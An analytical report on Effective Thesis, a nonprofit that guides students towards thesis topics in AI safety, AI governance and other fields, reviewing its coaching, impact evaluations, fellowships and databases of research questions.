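# Effective Thesis and student theses on AI safety and governance

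## From a list of topics to coaching (2017–2019)

Effective Thesis is a nonprofit that helps bachelor's, master's and PhD students choose thesis topics on problems its staff consider pressing, including artificial intelligence. David Janku, who had studied psychology at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, founded it in June 2017 with support from the Czech Association for Effective Altruism. Its method, thesis steering, is to try to influence which topic a student writes about in the hope of influencing their later career.

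A thesis, or dissertation, is a long piece of research that a student submits towards the end of a degree. Most European universities require one for the bachelor's, the master's and the doctorate. A supervisor advises the student, and a committee reads and marks the result. According to Effective Thesis' *Our Mission*, an undergraduate or master's thesis takes 300 to 600 hours, and a PhD thesis can take more than 6,000.

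Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. Its members often compare problems on three criteria, which Effective Thesis' *Introduction* explains to students: importance (how much welfare would improve if someone solved the problem), neglectedness (how little effort already goes into it) and tractability (whether more research would make progress). Following similar reasoning, the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, which dates from 2016, gave priority in its 2018 strategy to research on threats to humanity's survival, especially AI safety, because it thought the field neglected relative to the stakes. Low Czech salaries were another reason to back research, since they ruled out large donations but made research cheap. A very good PhD in mathematics or computer science might earn as little as 800 euros a month.

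AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including by making them do what people intend. AI governance is the study of the laws, institutions and policies that shape how people develop and use AI. Students in several departments can work on either. Among the coached students in Effective Thesis' *Finished Theses*, Lara Lawniczak wrote a sociology thesis on whether there are universal values that researchers could align AI with, and Brandon Perry wrote a political science thesis on the international governance of AI.

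### How a topic should lead to a career

The project's theory of change, the steps by which its work should produce results, starts with a student picking a thesis topic on a pressing problem. Over hundreds of hours of work, the student learns the literature and some methods, and makes contact with a supervisor, an outside researcher and perhaps a future employer. The student then uses this knowledge and these contacts to apply for a PhD on a related subject. The PhD takes years, and people tend to stay with its subject, so the student ends up as a researcher in that area. Effective Thesis' *Impact Evaluation* (2021) explicitly states that whole research careers are the goal and individual theses are the means. It relies on a study of how rarely researchers move far from their first topic.

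The link between the early thesis and the PhD is the weakest. In its report on 2019, Effective Thesis described the PhD as a "lock-in point" in many disciplines, after which changing direction gets harder. A bachelor's thesis commits a student to much less. On its introductory page, the project advised undergraduates and master's students with research ambitions to put their skills and a great supervisor ahead of working on a pressing problem right away, since they could probably switch when they chose a PhD. It added that lock-in seemed stronger in economics, psychology and engineering than in philosophy or the life sciences. So a bachelor's student's topic matters mostly because it affects what they choose next. Janku replied that many people settle on a PhD subject during the last year of an earlier degree, which makes that year a reasonable time to reach them, though he was unsure it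 was the right one.

The project aimed to redirect students who would probably become researchers anyway, rather than to add new researchers. Universities have far more research posts than EA organisations do, and other funders pay for them, so the approach could in principle grow without EA donors funding every salary. This works only if young academics are free to choose what they study. Janku thought established researchers had a good deal of freedom, but he admitted in the 2019 report that he did not know how hard institutions push students towards mainstream subjects or their supervisors' specialities.

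By 2021 Effective Thesis also had a stated policy of avoiding explicit EA labels. Staff worried that the movement's ideas would be distorted if they spread too fast, and that weak or harmful student work done under the EA name would damage its credibility. They therefore introduced students to a research direction, an area broader than a single thesis question, and offered optional contact with the EA community later. The policy also fit an older hope that the service might attract academically minded students who had never heard of EA or did not want to identify with it.

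### The list of 2017

The first design grew out of Janku's own bachelor's degree. Janku (2018) recalls in *How to choose a thesis topic that actually matters* that he knew roughly which area interested him but had no question, so he took a ready-made topic from a teacher and was relieved to stop searching. Most of his classmates settled for whatever topic was easily accessible. It also bothered him that nobody was likely to read the finished thesis.

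A list of topics from outside organisations would address both complaints. Janku asked organisations working on pressing problems which questions they wanted answered but had no capacity to research. The team turned these into topic profiles on a website, each with a case for why the topic mattered and some sources to start from. Students filtered the profiles by discipline and interest and chose one. The organisation that proposed the question would then advise the student, which was meant to motivate the student and make the result usable.

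Jan Kulveit, also of the Czech association, had suggested the original idea. After almost a year, he and Janku published a review of the project. Twelve students were working on listed topics. At an estimated 200 to 300 hours each, that came to 2,400 to 3,600 hours of extra research, on a budget of £5,400. They divided the budget by twelve to get roughly £450 per "trajectory change". That is generous, because most of the twelve had not finished their theses, let alone changed careers. The team had also spent about 1,500 hours on the project, or 125 per student, around half of what each student was expected to put in.

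Two students had finished their theses, both on AI safety, and were looking for jobs in the field, which appears to fit the theory of change. But both had also taken advice from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within EA, and had been in touch with other EA groups. Janku and Kulveit conceded that they could not easily tell how much the thesis had contributed.

Finding students was hard. A Google grant gave the project up to $10,000 a month in free search advertising, but after several months the ads had not brought in one student who wanted to work on a listed topic. Posts in EA Facebook groups and word of mouth worked better.

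The supply of topics caused more trouble. The leading EA research organisations were too busy to propose many, so the list depended on who had found the time. Wild animal suffering took up a large share because the organisation working on it had been helpful. Many topics were interesting but too big for a master's thesis or even a doctorate, and students would struggle to find supervisors for many of them. Janku and Kulveit also came to doubt that students could choose well from a list, since they had usually never written a dissertation and knew little about the wider research landscape.

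A commenter who had supervised undergraduate economics dissertations at Essex and Exeter disagreed with that last point. He or she had used a list of topics there and thought it worked well, particularly for applied projects built around an organisation's own data. If the analysis was poor, the organisation could ignore it. This is a fair defence of lists for a student who wants a job at such an organisation, but a weaker one for a student heading into academia, where the supervisor's interests matter more.

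### One call with a coach

In 2018 the project switched to coaching, one-to-one calls in which a coach helped a student choose or refine a topic and find people to work with. An EA Grant in August 2018 paid for a test. The coaches were volunteers, mostly researchers from the EA community. They usually held a single call with each student and spent about an hour on the case.

As Janku described the process, the coach considered the student's career goals, skills, interests and course requirements, and which supervisors were available, and then suggested topics, which the two discussed online. If nothing appealed, the student explained what was missing and the coach tried again. The service was free. Coaches did not help with the writing, but the project tried to connect the student with researchers working on the same problem.

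One commenter on the 2018 review suggested that students draw a grid of current topics in their field against EA problems and look for promising intersections. Janku replied that this was the plan, except that coaches would do the grid work because they knew the EA side better. They would have only one hour to do it.

The EA Meta Fund, which supported projects that build up the effective altruism movement, granted Effective Thesis $10,000 in August 2019. The fund's managers were attracted by how little input the project needed. In EA Funds' *July 2019* (2019), they compared one to three hours of a researcher's time with an average of 300 hours of student work. They were also impressed that the project had recruited 44 coaches, with room for at least twice as many students. They noted that effects on later careers were harder to measure.

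### What the first interviews found

Effective Thesis reported in its 2019 update that 111 people applied for coaching in the first five months. About a third sent very weak applications or needed something Janku could not provide. Another third stopped replying. The remaining third used the advice and then had an "impact interview" with Janku. On average, these students rated the coaching's usefulness 7.3 out of 10 and reported a counterfactual impact of about 50% on their plans for study, research or career. Counterfactual impact is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the programme.

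Both figures come from the fewer than forty students who stayed to the end, and they gave their answers to the founder. Janku himself noticed a further problem with the second figure. The interview script that Effective Thesis published includes questions about how impactful students think their topic is compared with others they could have chosen, and how likely they were to choose it before they found the project. In his notes on the script, Janku describes one student who would always give his own topic 9 out of 10, because he would already have switched if he knew of a better one. Another reasoned that any thesis makes so little difference to the world that 1 out of 10 was the honest score. An average of such answers shows that students gave the coaching a good deal of credit, but it doesn't measure how much changed.

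Janku also made his own estimate. For each student, he judged how good the change was and how much of it the project had caused. When he plotted the cases, they looked roughly log-normal to him, meaning that most values were small and a few were very large. The best cases were students who already planned on research and had substantially changed their focus, mainly because of the project. Some of this skew may come from the method, since a student had to score high on both judgements to count for much. Even so, if a few people account for most of the value, the average of 7.3 out of 10 across everyone is a poor measure of whether the project is working.

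Roughly two thirds of applicants wanted careers with a large research component. About a third were already very involved in EA, a third were moderately involved, and a third did not know of it. Those who dropped out were mainly people outside EA and people not planning research careers. Janku at first concluded that he should keep promoting the service inside EA, whose members seemed to benefit most. In the report on 2019, he leaned the other way because people deeply involved in the community could get similar advice from friends, so the project made less difference to them.

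### Specific topics, and who could supply them

The interviews also showed that specific topic ideas were among the things that most changed students' decisions, along with starting literature, a general direction within their discipline, and learning that a thesis could be about an EA problem at all. But coaches did not suggest specific enough topics, and this was the main limit on the project's impact. A third of the students said they had valued general advice on research direction, a third academic career advice, and a third help with a topic they had brought themselves. Janku rated the project's influence lower in the last two groups.

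In the 2019 update, he saw three possible explanations and did not decide between them. The coaching might need a better design, coaching might be the wrong way to deliver topics, or supplying sufficiently specific topics might be too difficult. Meanwhile, the website stopped promoting specific topics and moved to broad research paths for each discipline. It also gained a page of research agendas, documents in which organisations and researchers set out the questions they want answered. Effective Thesis' *Research Agendas* has separate headings for technical AI safety and AI governance. The arrangement was somewhat circular, because the site's entry for agricultural science, in a data file for its discipline pages, refers readers who want more specific suggestions to the coaching, where the shortage of specific topics had shown up.

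Janku's longer-term answer was to leave the topics to people with what he called "local knowledge". In the report on 2019, he argued that people midway through a PhD or near its end can often spot a good question in their own discipline and explain it to a younger student, and that asking them saves senior researchers' time. There were 173 applications and 67 impact interviews that year, and more students than before said they had received help with a specific topic. Among the 79 applicants whose preferences he knew, 16 were interested in technical AI safety, the most common choice, and 13 in AI governance.

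One of the report's best cases was a mathematics student who had applied in 2018. He already planned to write his master's thesis on AI alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making systems act as people intend, but could not find a supervisor at his university. His coach became his supervisor. He went on to co-author a paper and was applying for PhD programmes in AI safety. Cases like this left Janku unsure whether students mainly needed help choosing a topic.

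### Whether anyone used the research

A commenter on the 2019 update asked whether anyone had used the students' research. Janku replied that most of the theses were unfinished and asked what would count as use. The commenter said they meant a reference by a researcher, policymaker, charity or other organisation, and that they had thought this was the point of the project.

Janku acknowledged that he had promoted the project early on for the direct usefulness of its theses, but over the past year he had given this a lower priority. Influencing the focus of someone's career, or building their skills for later work, seemed to him much more valuable. Many organisations also did not seem ready to take this kind of help, and a thesis usually took about seven months, sometimes two years, which is slow for anyone waiting on an answer. He would track the use of theses and revise his view if the data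 warranted it.

The reply is consistent with the theory of change, but it means giving up the half of the original plan that dealt with theses nobody reads. It also makes success much slower to observe, because a citation can appear within months of a thesis, while Janku estimated that it took two to three years to learn how the project had affected a student's actual career choices.

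## Growth and two impact evaluations (2020–2022)

Effective Thesis received 174 coaching applications in 2020, one more than in 2019. In its July 2021 evaluation, it attributed the lack of growth to organisational changes and very little outreach. The EA Infrastructure Fund (formerly the EA Meta Fund) then gave it $239,200, about 24 times the 2019 grant.

*May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) gives the reasons for the grant. Michael Aird, the fund manager who assessed the application, considered the project's work and impact so far "decent but not amazing". He thought the need was worth addressing, the track record was reasonable for such a small budget, and the plans seemed pretty good. He would decide whether to recommend more money based on what the organisation did with this grant, so the next evaluation mattered for its funding as well as its planning.

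The grant was meant to pay for the equivalent of three full-time salaries for a year. By mid-2022 Effective Thesis had six paid staff (about four full-time equivalents) and four volunteers. They used the extra time to offer help beyond coaching, which Effective Thesis described on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. A database listed academics who might supervise theses in the recommended research directions, though students had to approach them on their own. A newsletter listed jobs, internships, conferences and grants for people with at most two years' experience. Effective Thesis also offered a database of PhD funding, a prize for finished theses, and an online community. Staff set up the community because about 20% of students had said the main benefit of the service was meeting people with similar research interests.

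Coaching applications rose to 294 in the year to June 2022, an increase of 69% according to Effective Thesis' *Activities and Impact Evaluation* for that year. The percentage is approximate because staff assigned the earlier figure of 174 to the calendar year 2020 in one evaluation and to the twelve months to June 2021 in the next. They had hoped that more of the new applicants would be unfamiliar with effective altruism. About 60% of users were already considerably engaged with it, and staff concluded that they were so far running something like an internal service for the EA community.

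### The 2021 evaluation

Staff sent each student a feedback form in the month after their thesis deadline or graduation, and a second form a year later. About 500 people had applied since 2017, but only about 104 had reached the first form by mid-2021. Forty-four of them (42%) answered. Most had applied in 2019 or 2020, so their answers concern the older, volunteer-run service.

About a third, or some fifteen people, said the service was mainly valuable for helping them choose a new topic or change the general direction of their research. More than half of these put the chance that they would have changed direction anyway at 40% or lower. By their own account, then, Effective Thesis probably steered roughly eight students in the way it intended. The other two-thirds mostly mentioned introductions, career advice, or help with refining an idea of their own.

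The second form went to about 100 people and received 15 replies. Twelve people answered the question about changes to their career plans, and four of them, about 4% of everyone asked, gave Effective Thesis more than half of the credit for the change. Staff thought there was too little data to draw a conclusion.

Staff also checked whether applicants who wanted to become researchers went on to do so, which the theory of change depends on. Among those whose thesis deadline had passed more than a year earlier, a third were still on track for a research career, 40% were not, and staff could not tell for the rest. Among applicants who had said they did not want to be researchers, 6% were on track. Asking students about their plans is therefore useful, but at least 40% of the intended audience had stopped pursuing a research career before a PhD could settle their research topic.

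Because Janku expected most of the impact to come from a few people, staff kept a list of the students they believed they had helped substantially. The 2021 evaluation calls these "best case studies" and the 2022 evaluation calls them high-impact cases. The list had 36 students by July 2021. Half of them mentioned an effect on their thesis topic, and 39% mentioned connections.

AI appears in this list under two headings that the evaluation does not define. "AI Governance/Policy" accounts for five of the 36 cases (14%), and "AI safety/governance" for one (3%). The single case under the second heading is only weak evidence of a poor result for technical AI safety, the most common interest among applicants in 2019. That heading covered 9% of applicants across all years, so one would expect about three cases, and a gap of two people could easily be chance. Its share of 2020 applicants was higher,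 at 13%, but most of them had not finished their theses, and the list went back to 2017. Together, the two headings account for 17% of the cases and 15% of all applicants. AI students therefore seem to have appeared on the list about as often as anyone else, with a tilt towards governance that is too small to read much into.

The pattern was clearer for prior knowledge of effective altruism (EA). About a quarter of all applicants had not heard of EA before they applied, and none of them made the list. Nearly half of those who rated their prior knowledge at zero dropped out before the first call, compared with 26% of applicants overall. Staff suggested that redirecting a whole career requires some commitment to EA principles. That is plausible, but the people who drew up the list shared those principles, which may have affected which students' paths they considered promising.

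### The 2022 survey

For the second evaluation, staff sent a survey to everyone who had used any service since June 2021, plus earlier coaching applicants who had finished their theses in the meantime. Of the 549 people contacted, 97 (18%) replied.

The 72 coaching applicants who replied rated coaching highest for widening their network and for career advice, and lower for refining or choosing a topic. This surprised staff, because topic choice was an important part of the calls. The result was also weaker by the standard of the 2019 update, in which Effective Thesis rated its influence lower when career advice was the main benefit. Topic choice mattered more among the 15 new high-impact cases. Eight of these students said the service had changed their direction or helped them work out a topic, and the same number mentioned internships, jobs and other research opportunities.

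The supervisor database did badly at its main purpose. Of the 25 users who replied, only two had found someone through it. One found a PhD supervisor and the other found a mentor for work unrelated to a thesis. The database was more useful to the organisers of summer research programmes on existential risk in Cambridge, Switzerland and Stanford, who used it to find between 5% and 30% of the mentors they needed. Most respondents who had applied for grants in the funding database thought they would have heard of those grants without it. The funders knew of at least seven applicants who had come from the website, three of whom got money.

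The newsletter seems to have been the best of the additions. About half of the 47 subscribers who replied had used something in it, and 67% said they had not heard of most of the opportunities elsewhere. Staff had expected other newsletters to list the same opportunities.

### From nine cases to 135

Effective Thesis then tried to estimate the cost of a high-impact case. It divided these cases into short-term and long-term. In short-term cases, a student had changed focus or gained a mentor, an opportunity or funding. In long-term cases, the help still seemed to affect the student's path nine months or more after graduation.

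Staff knew of nine short-term cases among people who had applied between June 2021 and June 2022. They made two adjustments for cases they could not see:

- About one person in five had answered the survey, so they multiplied by 5. The rate they used was 21.6%, which covers only people who had engaged with a service, for instance coaching applicants whom staff had put in touch with an expert.
- Only a third of the people helped that year had a thesis deadline before June 2022. Staff reasoned that the others had not yet had a chance to report, so they multiplied by 3.

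Multiplying 9 by 5 by 3 gives 135 short-term cases. In earlier years, about 53% of short-term cases had become long-term ones, and at that rate 71 of the 135 would do so. Effective Thesis had spent about $160,000 over the year, or about $1,200 per short-term case and $2,250 per long-term case.

Most of the 135 cases come from multiplying by 5, which is correct only if people who ignored the survey had benefited as often as people who answered it. A year earlier, staff had assumed that happier and more engaged students had filled in the form and that there was little impact among the rest. Under that assumption, the multiplication should be dropped, leaving 27 short-term and about 14 long-term cases, costing roughly $5,900 and $11,000 each.

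Some evidence supports the later view. The response rate among engaged users was only slightly higher than the overall 18%, so keen users do not seem to have been much more likely to reply. In 2021 staff acknowledged that more follow-up might uncover more cases. In 2022 they checked lists of prize-winners, fellows and grant recipients for names in their own database, and asked those people how much Effective Thesis had influenced them. All nine of the recent cases still came from the survey. If there were another 36 among students who had already finished, the search should probably have found a few, although many students do not win a prize or grant within a year of getting advice.

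Staff justified the factor of 3 by explaining that students get the form at their thesis deadline. But the 2022 survey went to everyone who had used a service that year, and 40 of the 72 coaching applicants who replied had not submitted a thesis. Two of the three students the evaluation gives as examples of high-impact cases were still studying. If some of the nine were also still studying, tripling the number adds imaginary cases for a group that had already had the chance to report. Some allowance for delay is fair, because students may benefit from the advice later, but a factor of 3 is probably too much.

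The table gives the result with each factor left out, always using the 53% conversion rate.

| Calculation | Short-term cases | Cost of each | Long-term cases | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 5 × 3, as published | 135 | $1,200 | 71 | $2,250 |
| 9 × 5, no allowance for unfinished theses | 45 | $3,600 | 24 | $6,700 |
| 9 × 3, no allowance for non-response | 27 | $5,900 | 14 | $11,000 |
| Known cases only | 9 | $17,800 | 5 | $33,500 |

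The conversion rate is also slightly too high. Staff divided 19 long-term cases by 36 short-term ones, but five of the 36 were included only because staff had just discovered them as long-term cases, so they were certain to count as conversions. Of the 31 short-term cases from earlier reports, the evaluation lists 15 as having lasted, or 48%. Using that rate would reduce the 71 to about 65, a minor issue compared with the other two questions.

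Staff acknowledged that 135 was probably still inflated, because people they had helped were more likely to respond. They could not tell by how much and left that to the reader's judgement, but they did not think it undermined the bigger picture. They also argued that their costs per long-term case were an upper bound, because some of the website's 18,723 new visitors that year must have acted on what they read without ever getting in touch. Counting these people would spread the same spending over more cases. Staff knew of a few, including Karolina Sarek, who discovered a charity through the site and later co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship.

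That does not follow, because staff divided the spending by an estimate 15 times larger than the number of cases they had seen. Website readers whom staff never saw make the true cost per case lower than $2,250, an overestimate of cases makes it higher, and nobody knows which effect is bigger. The year was also unusually cheap because the team had low salaries and no benefits for the first three months. Continuing the existing services, with some new research workshops, would cost $316,200 a year, so the cost per case would roughly double unless the number of cases did too.

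### Whether the research was extra

Still, a long-term case might be good value even at the $33,500 in the bottom row of the table. Staff assumed that each case led to a couple of extra years of research on a pressing problem, and suggested valuing those years, conservatively, at the researcher's salary. In most rich countries, two years' salary for a researcher is more than $33,500. The argument for the programme therefore depends less on the number of students than on whether that research would have happened anyway.

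Staff nominated cases based on how much they had influenced the student and how promising the student's path looked. Several compared new cases with old ones to keep the standard consistent. But they were judging their own work, and a very able student can look promising with or without coaching. They also searched harder in 2022 than in 2021, which may explain part of the rise from 11 new cases to 15.

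One of their examples fits the theory of change only loosely. A student found an undergraduate philosophy topic through the website, took a master's in psychology, and worked on biosecurity with a group at Stanford that he had first read about on the site. He thought this had probably earned him some extra points at the interview. He then accepted a place at Harvard for a PhD in moral psychology. The service may well have helped him, and he was sharing open questions from his biosecurity work with others, but he had left that field at the stage when, under the theory of change, a researcher is expected to settle in one.

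Another example is a master's student in mathematical logic and computer science who was already interested in AI alignment. The coach suggested a research fellowship, and the student got in. The student rated the service 10 out of 10 for finding opportunities and estimated an 80% chance that they would not have found that help elsewhere.

Figures like this 80% are the main evidence that Effective Thesis made a difference, but they come from a narrower question than the one that matters. The survey asked how likely students were to have "gotten this value some other way" if Effective Thesis had not existed. A student can be right that nobody else would have mentioned a fellowship and still have ended up in alignment research by another route. The question also confused people. Janku's *Exceptional Research Award by Effective Thesis (ETERA)* printed the answers of three students who had entered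 the organisation's thesis prize. One gave Effective Thesis 0 out of 10 for help with finding a supervisor, but the maximum score for how hard that help would have been to get elsewhere. Another gave it 10 for changing the direction of their research but thought they could probably have found the same help without it. Because the scale for help started at zero, students could not use it to report that the advice had made things worse. Staff planned to ask about harm the next time.

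The prize, held in autumn 2022, gave Effective Thesis the closest it had to a comparison group, since about half of the 35 entries came from students it had coached. Experts reviewed 25 of the theses without knowing the students' names or universities. Coached students scored higher for progress in their research direction and for likely benefit to the world, while the others scored higher for rigour and novelty. Good advice on topics could explain this pattern, but so could coached students already caring more about impact when they sought advice. The scores are also hard to compare because each reviewer saw only one thesis. Janku treated the result as indirect evidence. It has little bearing on AI because disproportionately few entries were on the subject. He wondered whether people in that field had their own prizes, or published in blog posts rather than theses.

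In principle, Effective Thesis could have picked at random which of its 294 applicants got coaching first, then compared them with the rest. Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes a randomised controlled trial of one-to-one careers calls that lasted about an hour, much like Effective Thesis's coaching calls. Animal Advocacy Careers registered its plans in advance, but warned that methodological difficulties limited what the results could show. A trial at Effective Thesis would have had its own problems. Students with a deadline can't wait long for coaching, and if only a few in a hundred become high-impact cases, a trial with 294 applicants would probably miss any difference in how many did. It could still have shown within months whether coached students chose different topics from the rest.

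## New programmes and AI thesis topics (2023–2026)

Effective Thesis does not seem to have raised the $316,200 a year that staff had estimated for continuing their existing services. It stopped taking on students for coaching, its main service since 2018. *1-on-1 Coaching* attributes this to "capacity constraints", while a notice elsewhere on the site cites "funding constraints". Both can be true, because a lack of money to pay advisers would limit capacity. Neither notice is dated, but the coaching notice refers students to a board of research questions whose AI section dates from August 2024, so the pause probably covered at least part of that year.

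In the meantime, students got a list of outside coaches, including a materials scientist and a specialist in UK university admissions. The only entry for AI safety was AI Safety Quest, which offered free advising calls. Students who paid for ChatGPT Plus could also consult a chatbot called the AI Thesis Mentor.

Joel was director from July 2023 to August 2024. Christine PX Tan is now executive director, and Janku sits on the board. Joel later appealed for donations on the EA Forum to hire more advisers in AI safety and other fields and to reach students in poorer countries. Four of the six team members Effective Thesis lists were previously its mentees or fellows.

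Under Tan, Effective Thesis relaunched in 2025 with two fellowships. The four-week Generalist track was for students who had not settled on a topic, and the three-month Specialist track gave a student a ready-made project with a mentor. According to Effective Thesis' *Key Services*, the first Generalist cohort was due to start on 19 May, in London or online. By the end of the year, the Generalist track had become the eight-week Accelerator, and the Specialist track was called the Fellowship.

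### The Accelerator

Students in the Accelerator work through modules and worksheets on their own and meet online once a week for an hour and a half. They compare possible topics, write a theory of change for their thesis and career, and get feedback from their group. At the end they submit a thesis proposal. To get a certificate, they need to submit the proposal and attend most of the sessions. The course is free and open to bachelor's, master's and PhD students. Effective Thesis expects it to take three to eight hours a week, or 24 to 64 hours in total, compared with at most 40 for the old Generalist track, which had almost the same curriculum.

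The course is for students who are still deciding, but staff advise them to arrive with a clear area of interest or a narrowed-down topic. It may therefore suit students who already have some rough ideas better than those who have none.

Effective Thesis staff lead some groups. Campus directors, who are often students themselves, lead the others, which usually have four to six people from the director's own university or city. Staff train the directors, who use the same curriculum and work about four or five hours a week, so the programme can grow without much extra staff time. But a student is less likely than a researcher to know which questions in a field are open, so these groups may face the same shortage of specific topics as the early coaching did. Events with outside experts, open to every group, may partly make up for this.

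Six of the nine campus directors help to run effective altruism groups, and a seventh is president of AI Safety Manchester. Staff also tell applicants that a basic understanding of effective altruism is helpful, whereas the 2021 policy was to avoid explicit EA labels. These ties probably mean that the Accelerator, like the coaching before it, mostly reaches students who are already close to the movement. An exception might be the group on AI safety in Southeast Asia that Shafira Noh led in an earlier autumn round. Noh was writing a master's thesis on compute governance (control of the chips and data centres that AI depends on) in the region.

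The latest cohort was due to run from mid-October to early December 2026, with applications closing on 25 September. Students who missed it can take a self-paced version, and Effective Thesis is recruiting campus facilitators for early 2027.

### The Fellowship and advising

The Fellowship resembles the 2017 list of topics, but with more selection and more help. An outside organisation or researcher proposes a project, and staff vet it. Students apply for a particular project and complete a test task. Staff interview promising applicants, and the mentor holds a final interview. Effective Thesis' *Fellowship* gives a deadline of 3 June and a start date of 15 July for the summer 2026 round.

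Fellows work up to ten hours a week for two or three months, or roughly 80 to 130 hours in total. That is less than half the time the organisation expects a bachelor's or master's thesis to take, so most fellows will have much left to write when the programme ends. Some pairs have continued for more than six months.

Most projects are unpaid, which matters less to students who have to write a thesis anyway than to recent graduates. In 2025 the programme was for final-year theses only, but it now also accepts graduates and independent projects.

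The third service, one-to-one advising, replaced coaching. Students discuss their thesis or career with a staff member, who may introduce them to someone in a network of more than 165 experts. In 2025, when the service was called mentorship, contact with an expert ranged from a single call to monthly calls. Staff recommended it to students who had a clear idea of their topic, so undecided students now have the Accelerator instead.

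### Results since 2022

No evaluation on the scale of the 2021 and 2022 reports appears to have followed the relaunch. Effective Thesis instead reports totals, which now stand at more than 2,000 students supported and more than 500 coached, but it does not define "supported".

The coaching total of 500 is either out of date or suggests that the organisation has coached very few people since June 2022. Roughly 800 people had applied for coaching by then. If 26% of them dropped out before the first call, as in the 2021 evaluation, nearly 600 had already had that call.

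In his appeal, Joel wrote that Effective Thesis had influenced at least 200 theses. The figure could be right, but "influenced" might mean anything from suggesting a new research direction to sharing a useful link, and he did not explain how the theses were counted.

Effective Thesis has also changed what its figure of "30+ countries" refers to. On a page of success stories, it described them as places where students' research "has been implemented", but its current list of totals lists them as countries "reached". The later wording is preferable. An online service could quite believably reach students in 30 countries, but implementation in that many would be remarkable, especially as several of the featured theses are about moral philosophy and the page names no country that adopted anything.

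Effective Thesis announced that the previous Accelerator cohort had rated its likelihood of recommending the programme at 9.5 out of 10. The announcement does not include the number of participants, or how many dropped out or did not answer the question. Even if everyone had answered, this rating would mainly show that people enjoyed the course. Effective Thesis could easily run a better test, because every participant who finishes has written a proposal. Staff could record each applicant's likely topic before the programme and ask someone outside the organisation to compare it with the proposal.

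### The 2024 database of AI questions

In 2024 Effective Thesis resumed supplying specific questions, which it had largely stopped doing in 2019. It published a prototype database of questions on AI safety, although the entries lean heavily towards governance. Each entry has fields for the question's source, description, academic discipline, degree level, funding, research support and location requirements.

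The questions come from people who know the field. Lewis Hammond contributed several on AI agents, including who should be liable when several companies' systems interact and cause harm. Ben Bucknall proposed studying how much access to AI models outside auditors need. Many others appear to come from an older list, *Some AI Governance Research Ideas*, whose organisers offered to help people find mentors and avoid duplicating work already under way.

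The fields are less useful than the questions. Many entries list the same three degree levels (undergraduate, master's and PhD) and the same note on funding, "Possibly, please contact us". Some descriptions are just "See paper". One entry's question is whether organisers had weakened a requirement for the 2021 round of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, though that round was already three years old when Effective Thesis compiled the entry. A few entries do include warnings that students need, for example that a project on China's nuclear deterrent may require reading Chinese.

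Effective Thesis' *Thesis Questions*, the page that links to the database, promises more, with background, possible methods and literature for every question, all "vetted for impact". One featured question asks how to design AI systems that reliably follow human values as they become more capable. The page recommends it for a PhD, although it fairly describes the whole field of AI alignment. The page is probably unfinished, since it has labels such as "[Submit a Question Button]" in place of buttons.

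### Projects with a mentor attached

Three of the six Fellowship projects in 2025 were about AI. They covered nuclear-AI risk, the geopolitics of AI governance, and compute governance, which Effective Thesis elsewhere described as semiconductor regulation. The mentors came from Uppsala University, the Institute for Progress (a US think tank), and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI risk nonprofit).

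The nuclear project is the easiest to trace. In January 2025 the Alva Myrdal Centre (2025), a centre for research on nuclear disarmament at Uppsala, announced a working group on AI governance led by Sophia Hatz. The group studies how AI affects the risk of nuclear war, what AI governance can learn from arms control, and whether AI could help verify disarmament. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *International AI Governance* names three fellows, Conrad Kunadu, Younes Kenbib and Joseph Getto, who also appear on Effective Thesis' list.

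The Fellowship seems to put students in touch with working research groups. However, Kunadu and Kenbib were already PhD candidates in international relations, and Getto was a master's student in conflict resolution. A project like this is more likely to give a doctoral student a thesis chapter or a side interest than to change the direction of their career.

Tao Burga's undergraduate thesis on the same theme, *AI-nuclear integration*, asked a good, narrow question: do people trust an AI adviser over the evidence in front of them? Burga gave 113 participants five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. In the last crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended striking first.

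Among participants whose AI adviser had been reliable until then, 11 of 35 (31.4%) launched, compared with 3 of 34 (8.8%) who had no adviser and 4 of 44 (9.1%) who had seen the AI fail badly in an earlier round. The groups were small. Burga points out that the effect may not be specific to AI, because no group received the same advice from a human.

Burga thanked Effective Thesis for introductions to experts in nuclear security and credited a professor, Herbert Lin, with suggesting trust in AI as a topic.

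### Other places to look

For technical topics, *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, is more informative than the database. It describes a range of open problems and cites earlier work on many of them. One is whether probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, can detect that the model is writing insecure code. Another is under what conditions a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Anthropic calls the list a "tasting menu" and offers no research support with it, so a student still needs a supervisor and a question small enough for a thesis.

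Governance students can choose from several lists of research questions. *AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and von Knebel, 2024) lists 78, including why companies release their models openly. In *AI governance and strategy*, Nathan and Erin grouped questions by theme and called for more high-quality empirical work. They acknowledged that neither had held a research post in AI governance, but their advice on data is still sensible, and it suits students because a modest dataset limits the scope of a thesis. interface's *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* summarises a paper by more than 30 experts, with an online repository of questions on the technical side of regulation.

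DAISI, a student group at Durham, takes a lighter approach. Its *AI safety project support* links to three lists of open problems and a page of funders, and directs students to Effective Thesis for advice on their projects. The group also offers to discuss research questions one to one. It has not tried to write its own list, which was probably wise because the entries in the 2024 database went out of date so quickly.

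### Narrowing a question: an illustration

One question in the database, contributed by Elizabeth Seger, is whether open-source AI is more like ordinary software, nuclear weapons, or something in between. Open-source here usually means that a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can run or modify it. Seger suggests comparing risks, the benefits of sharing, supply chains, and whether the technology favours attackers or defenders. She thinks both analogies can mislead, and that the useful task is to work out where each one helps.

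Each of those comparisons could be a thesis on its own. The versions below are only examples of how a student might narrow the question, and none is an Effective Thesis project.

A bachelor's student could write about supply chains alone. Seger notes that someone with the plans for a nuclear weapon would still struggle to get refined uranium. The thesis question might be, "What scarce resource does a user still need to misuse a model after downloading its weights?" The student would choose one type of misuse, such as online fraud, and work from published research. The answer would show whether the nuclear analogy holds in this one respect, which is enough for 300 hours' work.

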